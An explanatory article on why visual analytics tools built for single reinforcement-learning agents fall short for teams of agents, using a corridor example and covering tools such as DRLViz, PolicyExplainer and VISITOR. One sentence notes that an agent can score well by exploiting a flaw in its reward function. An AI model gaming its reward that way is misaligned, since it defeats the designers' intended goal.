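# Why visual analytics is harder for multi-agent than for single-agent reinforcement learning

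## Reinforcement learning with one agent and with several

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, or *agent*, receives observations of its surroundings, chooses actions and collects numerical rewards, and training adjusts it to collect more. Researchers have used the method to train programs that master the game of Go and control traffic lights. In multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), several agents learn in one environment. For example, each junction of a road network may have its own controller, and the cars that one junction releases arrive at the next.

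A trained agent is usually a neural network, and people cannot tell from its weights why it acts as it does. Visual analytics combines computation with linked interactive displays that let a person explore and explain data or a model. An engineer might use it to find when an agent chose badly and which inputs those choices depended on. Most published visual analytics tools for reinforcement learning deal with a single agent, as Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) observed in *MARLens*, which presents their own system for networks of traffic lights.

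### One agent

Single-agent reinforcement learning is usually modeled as a Markov decision process, or MDP. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, transition probabilities and a distribution over starting states. A *state* is a complete description of the environment at one moment. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, the environment moves to a next state *s′* with probability T(s, a, s′), and the agent receives a *reward* R(s, a, s′), which is a single number. One run from start to finish is an *episode*. "Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier history does not affect the probabilities of what comes next.

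The agent's *policy* π is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a | s) is the probability that it takes action *a* in state *s*. Its *return* is the sum of rewards from a given moment onwards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Transitions are random, so the same policy can produce different returns in different episodes, and learning aims to maximize the expected return. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return for an agent that starts in state *s* and follows its policy. The *action-value function* Q(s, a) is the expected return for an agent that takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy afterwards. The value of a state equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state, a relation called the Bellman equation.

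Albrecht and colleagues illustrate this with a Mars rover that has to bring samples back to base. It can drive straight down a steep slope, where it has an equal chance of arriving (+10) and of being destroyed in a fall (−10), so the value of this policy at the start is 0. It can also take a longer route past two sites. Each of the first two legs gives a reward of −1 if the rover gets through and −3 if it gets stuck, which has a probability of 10 percent on the first leg and 20 percent on the second. The last leg is safe and gives a reward of 10. With γ = 0.95, the value is 10 at the second site and 0.8 × (−1 + 0.95 × 10) + 0.2 × (−3) = 6.2 at the first. The same calculation for the start gives about 4.1. The longer route is therefore the better policy, although its first two rewards are negative.

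Many agents never receive the full state. A robot's camera, for example, shows only what is in front of it, so the robot has only an *observation*, which may be partial or noisy. The model is then a partially observable MDP, and a good policy may need past observations as well as the latest one. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, warns that a policy that reacts only to the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than one with memory. Many systems still use policies without memory.

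### Several agents

In Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines an agent's environment as everything outside the agent. When there are several learners, each one's environment includes the others, so the formal model must include their actions.

A Markov game models several agents acting in the same environment. *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu et al., 2017) uses a partially observable version, in which the agents share one set of states but each has its own actions and observations. The agents act simultaneously, and the next state depends on their whole *joint action* a = (a₁, …, aₙ). Each agent also has its own reward and tries to maximise its own expected return, so the agents' interests may coincide, conflict or partly do both. In a chase game from the same paper, the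 pursuers are rewarded whenever they collide with their prey, and the prey is penalised.

If all agents receive the same reward, the Markov game becomes a *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP), the usual model of a team. Its solution is a *joint policy*, which consists of one policy for each agent, each taking only that agent's own history as input. Amato writes the probability of a joint action as a product, π(a | h) = π₁(a₁ | h₁) × … × πₙ(aₙ | hₙ), where hᵢ is the history of agent i. The product means that, given their histories, the agents randomise independently, with no shared source of randomness.

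Whether agents share a reward or have separate ones is partly the designer's choice. The traffic lights in *MARLens* share the goal of short journeys, but Zhang and colleagues give each junction its own reward, which falls by 1 for each unit of queue at its own entrances and by 2 each time it changes its lights. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) explain in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that learns from its own performance may work against the common goal, while a shared reward directs every agent toward that goal but makes it hard to tell which agents earned it (the problem of credit assignment).

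A team can be treated as one large agent if a central controller receives every observation and issues every action. Any single-agent method then applies. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, controls all its units this way. But the number of joint actions grows quickly with the size of the team. Ten robots with four actions each have 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, joint actions, and each additional robot multiplies that number by four. A central controller also needs fast, reliable communication with every robot while they work.

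With separate policies, no single network has to choose among a million joint actions, but the best joint policy is still hard to find. Take two agents, each with two actions and two possible observations per step, in a task of four steps. Each agent can have 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different histories, which allows 2¹⁵ = 32,768 deterministic policies per agent and more than a billion for the pair. A fifth step raises the pair's total to over four billion billion. A finite MDP can be solved exactly in time polynomial in its size, but solving a Dec-POMDP exactly is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as "essentially doubly exponential" in the worst case. Practical methods aim for a joint policy that is good enough, and which one they find depends on how they train the agents.

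### Training the agents

Many of these methods train two networks per agent. The *actor* is the policy, which turns observations into actions. The *critic* estimates value and is used only to train the actor. In a simple version, the algorithm computes an error after each step, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), which is the reward plus the critic's discounted estimate for the new state, minus its estimate for the previous state. If δ is positive, the step went better than the critic estimated, so the algorithm adjusts the actor's weights to make the action more probable; if δ is negative, it makes the action less probable. The algorithm also uses δ to train the critic, moving V(s) towards r + γV(s′).

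The simplest way to train several agents is *independent learning*, in which each agent runs its own single-agent algorithm and treats the others as part of the environment. In independent Q-learning, for example, each agent estimates the values of its own actions from its own experience. Because the other agents are learning too, each agent's environment keeps changing (non-stationarity). Independent learning needs no common training phase and can perform well despite its simplicity.

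*Centralised training with decentralised execution* is the most common approach. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where the algorithm can use everything that every agent observes and does, provided that each finished policy can run on its own agent's information alone. Amato remarks that nobody seems to have defined the term formally, and usage varies. For example, Gross and colleagues call training centralised when all agents share the weights of one network, even though each agent feeds that network only its own observation.

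Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG, is the algorithm with which Lowe and colleagues helped to popularise centralised critics. Agent i has an actor whose only input is the agent's own observation oᵢ. It also has a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ), whose inputs are the actions of all agents and, in the simplest case, all their observations, which x collects. Training runs as follows:

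1. Each actor chooses an action, and the algorithm adds random noise so that the agents try new things.
2. The algorithm stores all observations, actions and rewards in a memory and later draws past steps from it at random.
3. For each critic it computes a target, rᵢ + γQᵢ(x′, a′₁, …, a′ₙ), where x′ holds the next observations and the a′ are the actions that the agents' policies would choose there. Slowly updated copies of the networks supply these quantities. The critic's estimate then moves towards the target.
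4. For each actor it holds the other agents' actions at their recorded values, works out which change in agent i's own action would raise the critic's estimate, and shifts the actor in that direction.

Each agent has its own critic, so the agents' rewards may differ or conflict. After training, the agents act through their actors alone, so altering a critic would not change their behaviour. The critics still hold information about how joint actions were rated during training, which may help to explain why an actor turned out as it did. A centralised critic estimates the return of the agents' current, separate policies, not the return that a central controller could achieve.

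Lowe and colleagues compared MADDPG with independent training on a small communication task. A speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target but can only send signals, while a listener can move but does not know the target. The listener reached the right landmark in 84.0 percent of trials with MADDPG and in 32.0 percent when the agents were trained independently with DDPG, the single-agent algorithm that MADDPG extends. In the failed runs, the listener typically learned to ignore the speaker and went to the middle of the landmarks.

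Centralised critics do not generally outperform independent ones. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, neither kind has a theoretical advantage, and that in experiments they often perform alike, with the centralised ones sometimes worse. Information about the other agents also adds variation that has little to do with an agent's own action. Amato adds that newer methods such as MAPPO, which also trains separate actors with a centralised critic, have largely replaced MADDPG. Transport research has kept MADDPG for longer. The survey *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) still presents it as a prominent algorithm, and the traffic lights in *MARLens* are trained with it.

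### The corridor example

Two robots, A and B, face a corridor with room for one. At the same moment, each chooses Enter or Wait without knowing the other's choice. They share a reward of 4 if exactly one enters, −4 if both do, and 0 if neither does.

| | B enters | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | −4 | 4 |
| **A waits** | 4 | 0 |

In the terms above, this is a Dec-POMDP with two agents, four joint actions and a single time step, so the return equals the reward. In the simplest version, where each robot observes the same thing in every episode, a robot's policy is a single number, the probability that it enters.

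The example is small, with a reward function that fits into four cells, so if the robots are still hard to explain, their number cannot be the reason. In the opposite case, a hundred robots work each in its own corridor and never affect one another. An analyst would have a hundred policies to inspect and would need a lot of screen space, but each policy would pose the same problem as a single robot's.

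In real multi-agent systems, some difficulties come from the number of agents and others from the agents' dependence on one another. Zhang and colleagues argue that a multi-agent system differs from a single-agent one in more than the number of agents, because the agents also interact. Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort the open problems into those that concern a single agent, those that concern several and those that concern training. The problems that concern several agents include grouping similar agents, which helps mainly when there are many, and measuring each agent's contribution, which is already a problem with two. A designer of visual analytics needs to know whether a difficulty comes from numbers or from dependence, because better ways of condensing a crowded display will help when there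 are many agents but may do nothing for the two robots at the corridor.

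## What visual analytics shows of a single agent, and what it assumes

Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) interviewed reinforcement learning experts for *VISITOR* and found that people who train a single agent mostly judge it by plotting its reward and watching videos of it. A reward curve shows whether the agent is improving but little about how it behaves, and a video covers one episode at a time. Visual analytics tools record much more of each episode, often including the network's internal activity. They also link their charts, so selecting a moment in one highlights it in the others.

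Most of the tools described here are early examples of the method and appeared between 2019 and 2023. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers published up to 2024 and counted ten that explain a policy by visual analysis. That was the fewest for any approach to explaining policies, compared with 88 that express the policy in a readable form, such as a decision tree. Of the ten, five are interactive toolkits, three map a network's internal representations and two plot performance measures. The list omits VISITOR and at least two other tools, so the true number is somewhat higher.

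### Projections and saliency maps

Two display techniques recur in these tools. The first is *projection*. A game screen, or the activity of one layer of a network, is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A method such as t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) plots each list as a dot on a flat map, so that similar lists tend to land close together. The axes have no set meaning, and the viewer has to work out what the dots in a cluster have in common.

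A *saliency map* marks the parts of an input image that most affect the network's output. It is a form of feature attribution, which scores each input by its contribution to the output. Some methods calculate how much the score of the chosen action would change if each pixel changed slightly. Others blur a small patch of the image, run the network again and measure how much the action probabilities or the value estimate change. A third group uses the weights of an attention module built into the network as the map. Saulières counts 32 works on saliency maps for reinforcement learning, with most of the experiments on Atari games.

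An early study, *Graying the black box* (2016) by Zahavy, Ben-Zrihem and Mannor, applied both techniques to deep Q-networks (DQNs), which estimate Q(s, a) for each action from images of an Atari game. The researchers projected the network's activity with t-SNE and used hand-made features, such as the agent's position, to identify the clusters. They concluded from the way play moved between clusters that the network had grouped the game's states into a hierarchy.

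### From training statistics to segments of play

A projection of this kind gives an overview of what a network has learned, but a person still has to connect it to particular moments of play. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) presents a tool for moving between the overview and those moments. Its example is Breakout, an Atari game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. For every step, the tool records the screen, the action (stay, fire the ball, move right or move left) and the reward, which is 1, 4 or 7 points for a brick, depending on its row.

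The user starts with statistics for all of training and works down to finer detail. *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning* (Gou, Yang and Zhang, 2019), a patent application that shares two authors with DQNViz, describes the same progression from charts of all training epochs to one epoch, then to one episode. A further view covers a short segment of play and can include a saliency map. In DQNViz, one epoch of play has 25,000 steps, too many to watch, so users can search it as they would search text. Each action has a digit, with 0 for stay, 2 for right and 3 for left. The search pattern `(20*30*){5,}` finds every place where the paddle went right and then left at least five times in succession, with or without pauses. The user can then replay the matching segments as video.

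Such searches revealed a fault in how the agent explored. During play it took a random action on 5 percent of steps. Some of these actions interrupted a purposeful move and made the agent lose a life, while others helped by ending a loop of aimless paddle movements. Wang and colleagues therefore wrote a rule that inserts a random action only when it detects a repeating pattern. Over 25,000 steps, averaged across ten runs, the agent scored 4,899 points with this rule, using about 503 random actions. It scored 3,781 with random actions on 2 percent of steps, which is nearly the same number of actions, and 4,199 with 5 percent. This is good evidence that the display led its designers to a useful finding, but it does not show how often other analysts would find something similar.

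DQNViz draws the path of a paddle that moves along a line, and this kind of drawing is not easily applied to other tasks. *ReLVis* (Saldanha, Praggastis and colleagues, 2019) was designed for robots and other systems with continuous movements. It reduces each episode to a "squiggle", a thumbnail of its path through a projection of the states, and arranges the squiggles by reward and by training time. In a task where the agent swings up a pendulum, Saldanha and colleagues saw it learn a double swing first and a more direct single swing later. They tested the tool on three such use cases of their own. *Vizarel* (Deshpande and Schneider, 2020) linked plots of states, actions and rewards, and added a projection of the *replay buffer*, the memory of past steps from which MADDPG and some other algorithms learn. Vizarel was a prototype, and the paper reports no user study.

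### An agent's memory

Records of screens and actions alone will not explain a choice that depends on something the agent saw earlier. *DRLViz* (Jaunet, Vuillemot and Wolf, 2019) examines the memory of an agent in the video game Doom. The agent has to stay alive for 525 steps while its health falls by 8 points every eight steps. A health pack restores 20 points and a poison vial removes 30. The agent has a 90-degree field of view, so it needs to remember packs it has passed. Its memory is a vector of 512 numbers between −1 and 1. At each step, a recurrent network computes a new vector from the previous one and the current image, and the agent's action depends on the new vector.

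DRLViz records this vector at every step, along with the image, the action probabilities, the agent's position and health, and the items in view. The main display is a grid with one row for each memory element and one column for each step. Blue marks negative values and orange marks positive ones. The rows have no natural order, so the user sorts them, for example by how much each element's average during a chosen interval differs from its average over the other steps. Timelines beneath the grid show the agent's health, the items in view and the "ambiguity" of each decision, which is 1 minus the variance of the action probabilities. Other panels show a map of the agent's path, a t-SNE projection with one dot for the memory at each step, and the video, which the user can overlay with a saliency map.

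In one episode the agent died after picking up three poison vials. When the user sorted the memory for that interval, the top element was one that turned blue when the agent picked up a vial and then slowly returned to orange. It seemed to track the agent's health, which is never given to the agent as an input. But the element did not react to the second-to-last vial. In the video, the agent tried to steer around this vial and touched it once it was out of view. Jaunet and colleagues suggest that the memory therefore still indicated good health when the agent picked up the final vial 20 steps later.

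Explanations like this are hypotheses, and a pattern in one episode can mislead. Three experts tried DRLViz on a different agent, which had to collect four items in a fixed order. One expert found an element that seemed to record whether the agent had seen the green armour, but other episodes showed that the red armour affected it too. All three rated the t-SNE projection the most useful view and agreed that the agent dealt with one item at a time. The group was small and not wholly independent, since one expert had designed the agent and its task and had helped design DRLViz.

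Jaunet and colleagues also set chosen elements of the memory to zero and let the first agent play 100 more episodes. It survived an average of 504 steps with its full memory, 494 with only the 256 most active elements, and 462 with just 12 elements that they had identified in DRLViz. A small part of the memory was evidently enough for fairly good play, although the agent with 12 elements ran in circles and bumped into walls. They did not try 12 elements chosen at random, so it is unclear how much their selection mattered. In *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later let users disturb memory cells interactively to find out what they store.

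### Questions about a decision

DRLViz is for specialists, who already know what a recurrent network is. In *Why?*, Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021) present PolicyExplainer, which they designed for people without that training. It explains why the agent takes an action in a state, why it does not take another, and when in general it takes a given action.

The tool collects the agent's states, its chosen actions, its rewards and its Q-values. It then fits a decision tree that predicts the action from the features of the state. Each path from the root of the tree to a leaf is a rule of the form "if these features lie in these ranges, take this action". The answers come from the rules:

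- For "why", the tool shows the rule that covers the state.
- For "why not", it finds the most similar state in which the agent does take the other action, and shows the two rules together.
- For "when", it shows the three rules for that action that cover the most states.

One example is a robot that can carry two boxes but always delivers them one at a time. A user sees it pass a box and asks why it moved east instead of picking the box up. The rule for moving east requires room for one more box, which means the robot is already carrying one. The rule for picking up requires room for two. The user now knows when the robot picks up boxes, but not why training led to such a cautious policy.

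The tree agrees with the policy in at least 99 percent of states. Mishra and colleagues overfitted it deliberately, reasoning that they had every state and did not need it to generalise. That reasoning is weaker for one of their three test cases, an agent that recommends drugs for HIV patients, because its states are continuous and they extracted 568 of them. Even perfect agreement on actions would not establish *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what drives the behaviour, because a network may rely on other features that correlate with those in the tree.

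Ten computer science students compared PolicyExplainer with an earlier system that answers in text. They rated PolicyExplainer's explanations as easier to understand and more helpful for trust, and all ten preferred it. Several gave up on the long text answers. Three HIV researchers also found PolicyExplainer easy to use. However, the students judged for themselves when they had understood an explanation, and the comparison did not test whether they could predict what the agent would do next.

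Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, in *Why did my AI agent lose?*, put the questions to the user instead. Their tool adapts the after-action review, a US Army procedure, to an agent that plays a custom game built on the StarCraft II engine. The user predicts what the agent will do, watches what it does and writes down why it did it, using a tree of the futures the agent considered. In their invented example, a user reviewing a lost game discovers that the agent had predicted its opponent would buy one unit of one type, but the opponent bought nine of another.

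### Paths through the states

VISITOR combines several of these ideas and works with any environment or training algorithm. It records episodes from different agents, or from versions of one agent saved at different stages of training (*checkpoints*). Each record includes observations, actions, rewards, value estimates and network activity. The tool places all the states on one map using UMAP, a projection method that Metz and colleagues preferred to t-SNE because it better balanced overall layout and local detail. A line joins each state to the next, so an episode becomes a path across the map.

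The "decision point" view merges nearly identical states, bundles the paths between them and highlights where paths split or join. Another view shows the map of states beside a map of the network's activity. If states that look different on the first map are close together on the second, the network may not yet distinguish them. A further view maps the transitions between states. The user can also compare the agent's value estimate with the reward it later collected. A gap between the two suggests the agent needs more training in that part of the game.

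Six experts tried the first version and made little use of the map, which they found hard to interpret. Metz and colleagues then added several of these views, and four experts, two of them new, tested the revision. Across both rounds, all eight experts identified critical events in Breakout. In Seaquest, the agent shoots enemies under water while its oxygen runs down. Four of five experts noticed that the better-trained versions had learned to surface for oxygen, but only two realised that the agent has to collect divers before it can refill. These success rates are more informative than ratings of usefulness, but the study had no comparison group. The experts relied heavily on the reward chart and the pictures of the game, so they might have found much of this without the map.

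### Five assumptions

These tools rely on assumptions that are easy to take for granted when only one agent is learning. In the corridor example, suppose robot B is switched off and stays outside. Robot A then earns 4 by entering and 0 by waiting. A log of robot A's observations, actions and rewards is easy to interpret because all the assumptions in the table hold.

| Assumption | A display that relies on it |
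|---|---|
| One policy produces the behaviour. | PolicyExplainer's decision tree |
| With the environment fixed, the same action in the same state has the same consequences. | PolicyExplainer's Q-values |
| The reward reflects the agent's own actions. | VISITOR's reward chart |
| Attribution to the agent's inputs accounts for its decision. | Saliency maps in DQNViz and DRLViz |
| A person can follow a replay of the episode. | Video playback in DQNViz and DRLViz |

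None of them holds perfectly even for one agent.

**One policy.** PolicyExplainer can fit a single decision tree because a single rule links states to actions. If two policies had produced the data and chose differently in the same state, no tree could reproduce both choices. A learning agent already causes this problem, since its policy changes during training. Saldanha and colleagues watched a two-legged robot learn to walk and later return to failed ways of moving. A replay buffer mixes the choices of many past versions of the policy, and exploration adds random actions, which DQNViz marks separately. The states in the data also change with the policy. Someone evaluating an image classifier can choose the test images, but Metz and colleagues point out that an analyst of an agent controls only the starting states, and the policy affects which states follow. The usual remedy is to study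 a saved checkpoint, which is a single policy however unsteady the training was.

Visual analytics of a single agent assumes that taking the same action in the same state always has the same consequences or, in a random environment, the same probabilities of each consequence. Mishra and colleagues estimated these probabilities in one test case, a taxi on a small grid, by trying every action a set number of times in every state and counting how often each next state followed. The results describe future play only if the probabilities stay the same. They can appear to change when the agent observes only part of the state. In Doom, for example, two places may look the same to the agent, but a step forward may lead to a health pack in one and a wall in the other. The environment itself is stable in this case, and a fuller description of the state would remove the discrepancy.

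He, Lee and colleagues (2020) explain in *DynamicsExplorer* that developers usually train a robot's policy in simulation, because practice on real robots costs too much, and that the policy may then fail in the real world. The StarCraft II agent comes closest to the multi-agent case, because the results of its purchases depend on what the other player buys. The same purchase in the same position can therefore turn out well or badly.

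In the VISITOR study, the experts used the chart of the agent's reward to find moments worth examining. When the curve jumps, the analyst looks at the actions that came before, assuming that some of them earned the reward. It is often unclear which ones did. In Breakout, the agent scores when the ball reaches a brick, some time after leaving the paddle, and Jaunet and colleagues note that a reward can stem from decisions arbitrarily far back. Chance can also affect the reward, as when health packs happen to lie near the agent's starting point. Saldanha and colleagues add that an agent can score well by exploiting a flaw in the reward function without learning the intended behaviour. Still, with one agent in an otherwise passive environment, only that agent's decisions could have earned the reward.

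A saliency map can show which parts of the current image influenced a decision, but nothing outside that image. In one DRLViz episode, the agent had three health packs in view, all within eight steps, yet it turned away and collected others that were out of sight. No map of the current image could highlight those packs. In the experts' task, one expert noticed that the saliency map did not highlight the last item on the list when the agent came across it too early, but did once the agent had collected the rest. What the agent remembers apparently changes which inputs matter. Metz and colleagues argue that successive decisions are too closely connected for single-image attributions to explain them in isolation. None of the experts they interviewed regularly used attribution maps, and some doubted that the maps were valid. With a single agent, the missing information is at least inside that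 agent, where analysts can look for it with a tool like DRLViz.

Visual analytics of a single agent assumes that a person can follow a replay of one sequence of decisions. The most obvious obstacle is length. An epoch in DQNViz has 25,000 steps, and some episodes in VISITOR run to thousands. In DRLViz, each cell of the memory grid shrinks below one pixel once an episode exceeds about 1,200 steps and the memory about 800 elements. Pattern searches and timelines help the user choose what to watch, and Tabatabai and colleagues added a view of the whole game so that a reviewer could decide which of up to 40 decision points to examine. Some tasks also have no natural picture to replay. The HIV agent's state is a set of six measurements, such as counts of infected cells, which PolicyExplainer draws as lines across parallel axes.

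## Why separate accounts of each agent do not add up to the team's behaviour

An engineer with several trained agents can use a single-agent tool such as DRLViz or PolicyExplainer on each of them. Each resulting account describes how often the agent takes each action, which inputs affect its choice, and what rules approximate its policy. All these accounts can be accurate and still not explain why the team succeeds or fails. They describe *individual behaviour*, the pattern of one agent's actions considered apart from what the others are doing. *Joint behaviour* is how often each combination of the agents' actions occurs and in what circumstances. Someone who knows the joint behaviour can work out each agent's individual behaviour by adding up the combinations in which that agent takes a given action, but someone who knows only the individual behaviours usually cannot work out the joint behaviour.

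### Two teams with identical charts

Suppose a light at the corridor shows green to one robot and red to the other, chosen at random in each episode, and a robot enters when it sees green. Each robot then enters in half of the episodes, and exactly one enters every time, so the team always earns 4. Without the light, if each robot tosses its own coin to decide whether to enter, each still enters half the time, but the team's expected reward is only 1.

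| Joint action | Reward | Probability with the light | Probability with coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both enter | −4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Only A enters | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Only B enters | 4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Neither enters | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| **Expected reward** | | **4** | **1** |

In both cases, a bar chart of each robot's actions has two equal bars, but the same charts fit many other teams. Let q be the probability that both robots enter. If each enters half the time, then A enters alone with probability 1/2 − q, so does B, and neither enters with probability q. The expected reward is 4 − 12q, where q can lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2. If a miswired light showed both robots the same colour, q would be 1/2 and the average reward would be −2. The charts would determine the expected reward only if the robots were predictable. For example, if A always enters and B always waits, only one joint action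 is possible.

The team with the light still obeys the rule that agents act independently given their own histories, because each robot's colour fixes its action. The correlation comes from what the robots observe:

P(a_A, a_B) = Σ P(h_A, h_B) × π_A(a_A | h_A) × π_B(a_B | h_B)

The sum runs over all pairs of histories. A chart for one robot averages over only that robot's histories, so it leaves out P(h_A, h_B), the joint probability of the two robots' histories. The chart therefore doesn't show that one robot sees green exactly when the other sees red. The robots' actions are correlated here even though neither affects the other.

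*Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) contains a similar example. Two agents each choose between two actions without seeing the current state. They gain R if both choose the action that suits the state and lose R otherwise. If each flips its own fair coin, they average −R/2 per step. If they choose alike by following a shared random signal, whose source the paper calls a *correlation device*, the average rises to 0. The correct action alternates in this example, so two agents that remember their last move can alternate together without such a device and gain R at every step. Corridor robots that remembered earlier episodes could also take turns. Their action charts would be the same as before, but an analyst would find no light in their observations.

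A log of both robots' actions reveals the difference. This can be tested by pairing each of A's actions with an action that B took in another, randomly chosen episode, which leaves each robot's own record unchanged. For the robots with the light, the average reward calculated from the shuffled pairs falls from 4 to about 1, while for the coin tossers it stays at about 1.

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) applies tests of this kind to groups of ten language models. Each model guessed a whole number, and the ten guesses had to add up to a hidden target. The models could not see one another's guesses and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all adjust in the same way, the total swings back and forth past the target, so they need to adjust differently. One of Riedl's shuffles shifts each agent's series of guesses in time, which keeps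 its individual pattern but breaks its alignment with the others. Another mixes up which agent made which guess. With plain instructions, the groups showed little coordinated alignment. Giving each model a persona produced stable differences between the agents, and adding an instruction to think about what the others might do made these differences complementary. These agents did not learn the game by reinforcement learning, but the tests need only a record of actions, so they would also work for agents that did.

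A team's reward curve can hide differences in how its agents behave together. *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) describes three agents trained 50 times in a landscape with three hills, where each agent earns reward by climbing any hill. Two of the runs ended with similar returns, though the agents had gone to different hills. A model trained on recorded movements produced a map of joint behaviour and a separate map for each agent. The model assigns each episode a joint code, which shapes a local code for each agent, and it predicts the agents' actions from the local codes. The two runs are far apart on the joint map but close together on agent 1's map, because agent 1 did the same thing in both, so someone who inspected only that agent would have thought the runs were alike.

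The hills task requires no coordination, so it is an easy test. In a second task, two agents earn reward when each stands in one of two circles, unless both choose the second circle, so going to the second circle is a good choice only if the other agent goes to the first. Here too the method found clusters of joint behaviour and linked them to clusters for each agent. On OpenAI's hide-and-seek game, its clusters closely matched labels assigned by human experts.

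### Treating the team as one agent

If individual charts omit the combinations, an analyst could record the combinations and treat the whole team as a single agent. The argument for doing so runs as follows:

1. At every step, the agents' choices form one joint action.
2. The rule that turns the team's observations into joint actions is therefore a single policy.
3. Single-agent tools can explain any policy, whatever its actions consist of.
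4. Single-agent tools are therefore enough for a team.

A team can sometimes be treated as a single agent. Whiteson's lecture slides *Cooperative Multi-Agent RL* (2018) describe a team whose members all see the full state and share one reward. Such a team is equivalent to an MDP in which each action has several parts. Saulières sorts explanations by whether they concern an agent's policy, a particular sequence of its interactions with the environment, or a particular action, and each of these has an obvious counterpart for a team. Treating the team as one agent also removes the ambiguity at the corridor, because a reader can tell the light from the coins at a glance in a chart of the four joint actions.

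The argument has a problem when agents see different things. A decision tree fitted to the whole team's observations describes a central controller that receives all of them, but the team has no such controller. The tree could contain the rule "A enters when B sees red", which would match every episode recorded with the light even though A's network has no access to B's camera. If that camera jammed on red, the rule would predict that A enters every time, but A would still enter half the time.

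An agent on its own can also summarise its partial view as a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, which gives an analyst a single belief to study. Team members with different histories have different beliefs. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* gives the lack of a shared belief as a reason why single-agent solution methods do not carry over directly. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2025) observe in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* that most explanation methods for multi-agent systems focus on centralised systems and do not address the uncertainty that arises when agents act separately.

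How much this matters depends on why the team is decentralised. Whiteson distinguishes "natural" decentralisation, imposed by limits on sensing and communication, from "artificial" decentralisation, which designers adopt to cope with the number of joint actions. In the artificial case, the agents may all see the same state, and then a decision tree fitted to that state uses no information that any agent lacks.

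A single agent has one reward, which a tool can plot over time. When agents have different rewards, plotting them as one curve requires choosing how to combine them, and that choice affects what the plot shows. Suppose that catching the prey in a chase game gives a lone pursuer 10 points and takes 10 from the prey. The rewards sum to zero whether the prey always escapes or never does, so a chart of the total stays flat throughout training. The analyst can plot the two rewards separately, but that no longer treats the agents as one. This problem does not arise when a team shares a single reward.

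A team of n agents with five actions each has 5ⁿ joint actions, n(n − 1) ordered pairs of agents (counting A's effect on B separately from B's effect on A), and 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty groups.

| | 4 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Joint actions | 625 | about 9.5 × 10¹³ |
| Ordered pairs | 12 | 380 |
| Non-empty groups | 15 | 1,048,575 |

For a team of twenty, DQNViz would need some 95 trillion action codes, one for each joint action, and a user of PolicyExplainer would have as many alternatives to ask about. A log of 25,000 steps contains at most 25,000 different joint actions, so a display can leave out the rest. But unless the team repeats a small set of joint actions, most of those in the log will appear only once or twice, too rarely for an analyst to estimate how often the team chooses them. Gross and colleagues add that the number of joint states also grows exponentially, so testing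 a team takes more resources than testing one agent.

Pairs are far more manageable, since the 380 ordered pairs among twenty agents fit in a 20-by-20 grid, but looking only at pairs can still miss the pattern that matters. For example, a team of three robots might always send out either exactly two robots or none, with all four possibilities equally likely. Any two of the robots would then appear to act independently, each going out half the time, and the rule would be visible only in a record of all three.

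*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) describes a way to measure such patterns. The method divides the information that several sources give about an outcome into information available from only one source, information that several sources duplicate, and *synergy*, which is available only from the sources together. In the example of the two coin-tossing robots, the outcome could be whether exactly one robot entered. Knowing only A's action or only B's leaves the probability at one half, but knowing both determines the outcome. Each action alone therefore gives 0 bits of information, and the two together give 1 bit, all of which is synergy.

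However, synergy does not measure how well a team works together. With the light, exactly one robot enters every time, so the outcome is certain and synergy is zero, yet this team earns four times as much. In Riedl's guessing game, synergy and duplicated information predicted success only in combination. The full calculation is also impractical for large teams, because the number of terms grows so fast that Riedl and Rosas call it intractable for six or more sources. Analysts can instead examine every pair or triple, or compute a single number for the balance between synergy and duplication. Each of these methods can miss something, and analysts have to choose one before they know which groups matter.

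### What single-agent methods do explain

Single-agent tools can still explain an individual agent's decisions. After centralised training with decentralised execution, each actor runs on its own agent's information, so other agents can affect its choice only through that information. A saliency map for robot A should highlight the light, and "A entered because its light was green" is then a correct explanation of A's decision.

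The joint behaviour comes entirely from the policies and the environment, so anyone with all the policies and a simulator can run them together and observe every combination. Separate summaries of the agents do not add up to this behaviour because each is made after averaging over everything the other agents were doing. Entering is a good idea for A because B sees red at that moment and will wait, but the explanation of A's decision omits this. If the miswired light showed green to both robots, A's saliency map and explanation would be exactly the same, and the robots would collide.

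Poupart and colleagues accept this division of work. They write that "we can study each agent independently" for problems that concern a single agent, such as detecting biases it picked up in training, breaking its decision into steps or editing its policy. Problems that involve several agents include decoding the messages they send one another.

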